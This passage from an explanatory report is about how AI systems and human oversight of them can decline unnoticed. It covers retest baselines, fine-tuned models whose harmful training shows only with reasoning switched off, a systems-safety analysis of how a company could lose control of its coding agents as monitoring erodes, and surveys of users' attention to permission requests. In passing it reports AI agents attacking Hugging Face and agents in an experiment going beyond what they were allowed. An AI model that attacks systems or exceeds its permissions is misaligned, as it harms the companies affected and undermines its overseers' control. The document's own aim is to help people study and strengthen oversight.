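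Kaplan describes two things a retest needs before anyone can trust its result. The first is a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. Kaplan cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, in which answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The second is a statement of the smallest change the test can reliably detect, because without it "no change found" means little.

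To see whether such a test works, Kaplan trained copies of two small models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. He then asked the copies questions such as whether they would accept being shut down. The copies stand in for stages of a decline, since no single model got worse over time.

The model that answers directly behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. The model that reasons before answering looked the same as a copy trained only on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With its reasoning switched off, it also got steadily worse. So a fixed test can miss a real change if operators use the model with different settings from the testers. An average over many kinds of question can also miss a change, because some kinds were affected much more than others.

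A single researcher made these measurements on two small models. They do not show how often fixed tests miss changes in commercial systems, but the second Claude case shows that it happens. A retest, like a control chart, needs a fixed baseline, so a company should compare each new version with an old one, not only with the previous one.

### How oversight could loosen

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) considers how an AI company might gradually lose control of the coding agents it uses on its own software. It uses three methods from safety engineering to analyse a fictional but typical company, based on public documents.

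- STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) treats a published plan as a design and looks for missing parts. The researchers found that companies describe limits on what agents may access and do, but don't say who keeps the policies behind those limits up to date.
- STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) maps who controls what and asks how each control could fail. In one scenario, the order to stop an agent comes after the harm.
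- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) asks whether ordinary variation in everyday work could add up to danger even though nothing breaks.

The third method produced the clearest account of drift. One set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Over weeks and months, people grant permission exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it, but the same pressures drive them all and they all weaken oversight, much as in Rasmussen's model.

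Declines compound when several safeguards weaken together. If three independent safeguards each miss one problem in ten, one problem in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each safeguard slips until it misses three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through, a 27-fold increase even though each safeguard has become only three times worse.

As with the shuttle's safe returns, the fact that a rule has caught nothing is weak evidence for removing it. A rule meant to catch an event that happens about once in five years will catch nothing in a given year about 82% of the time, even if it works perfectly.

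In another pattern, which Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation, people add an agent's code and tests to the company's software. The agent then uses that software as an example for its next task, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal. After some months, the agent's own habits have shaped the tests and standards meant to catch its mistakes. Pauly's fisheries scientists also accepted a changed state as normal, but they set the standard themselves.

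These patterns are inferences, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They worked from public documents, which describe how companies say they operate, and did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in practice. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently. The method also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do their job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

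Companies could check for this kind of drift with records they probably already have. The researchers suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of agent-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. Companies could plot any of these on a control chart.

### Attention to permission requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they change files or run commands, and users oversee them partly by answering these requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others about how they handle the requests. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined over time, and 70.1% said they paid close attention.

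The 25.2% includes both people who were never very attentive and people who became less attentive. The share who said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 33.6%, is closer to a measure of decline. One interviewee was concerned at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Asked about overseeing agents more generally, 31.8% said they stepped back once an agent had proved reliable.

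These data are self-reported by volunteers recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6% is too low. Inattentive people may also be poor judges of how attentive they are.

Paying less attention can be reasonable, since someone who has seen hundreds of harmless requests from an agent has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, but we can't tell from that figure whether the users are careless. If 93% of the requests were fine, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93%. To measure attention, researchers need requests that a user ought to refuse. In one experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work that included such requests, and they explicitly approved most of the actions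 in which the agent went too far.

A decline in oversight can also hide a decline in the system. If the 500-case system's error rate doubles over a year while its reviewers, reassured by the good start, catch a smaller share of the errors, the number they catch may not rise.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 500 cases | 10 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
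| Errors on record | 8 | 8 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 12 |

If an AI system makes more errors while its reviewers catch a smaller share of them, the number of recorded errors can stay flat, and a control chart of that number would show no change. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured both the error rate and the share that reviewers catch in a working AI system. A company could test for this by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

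### Failures that arrive quickly

AI systems can go wrong quickly as well as by slow drift. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 took days. The faults in Claude began on particular dates, and the models in Şenol's conversations lost most of their accuracy within 20 turns. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a sudden version of the problem they study. When a company replaces the model behind its agent, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model.

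Quick failures need different safeguards, such as monitoring during the work and the authority to stop an agent immediately. In the companies Carlucci and colleagues used for their analysis, monitors review an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may come after people have accepted the code. A monthly retest would not help much with quick failures either, but it would help with a system whose answers get slightly worse every week, where no single session gives anyone a reason to step in.
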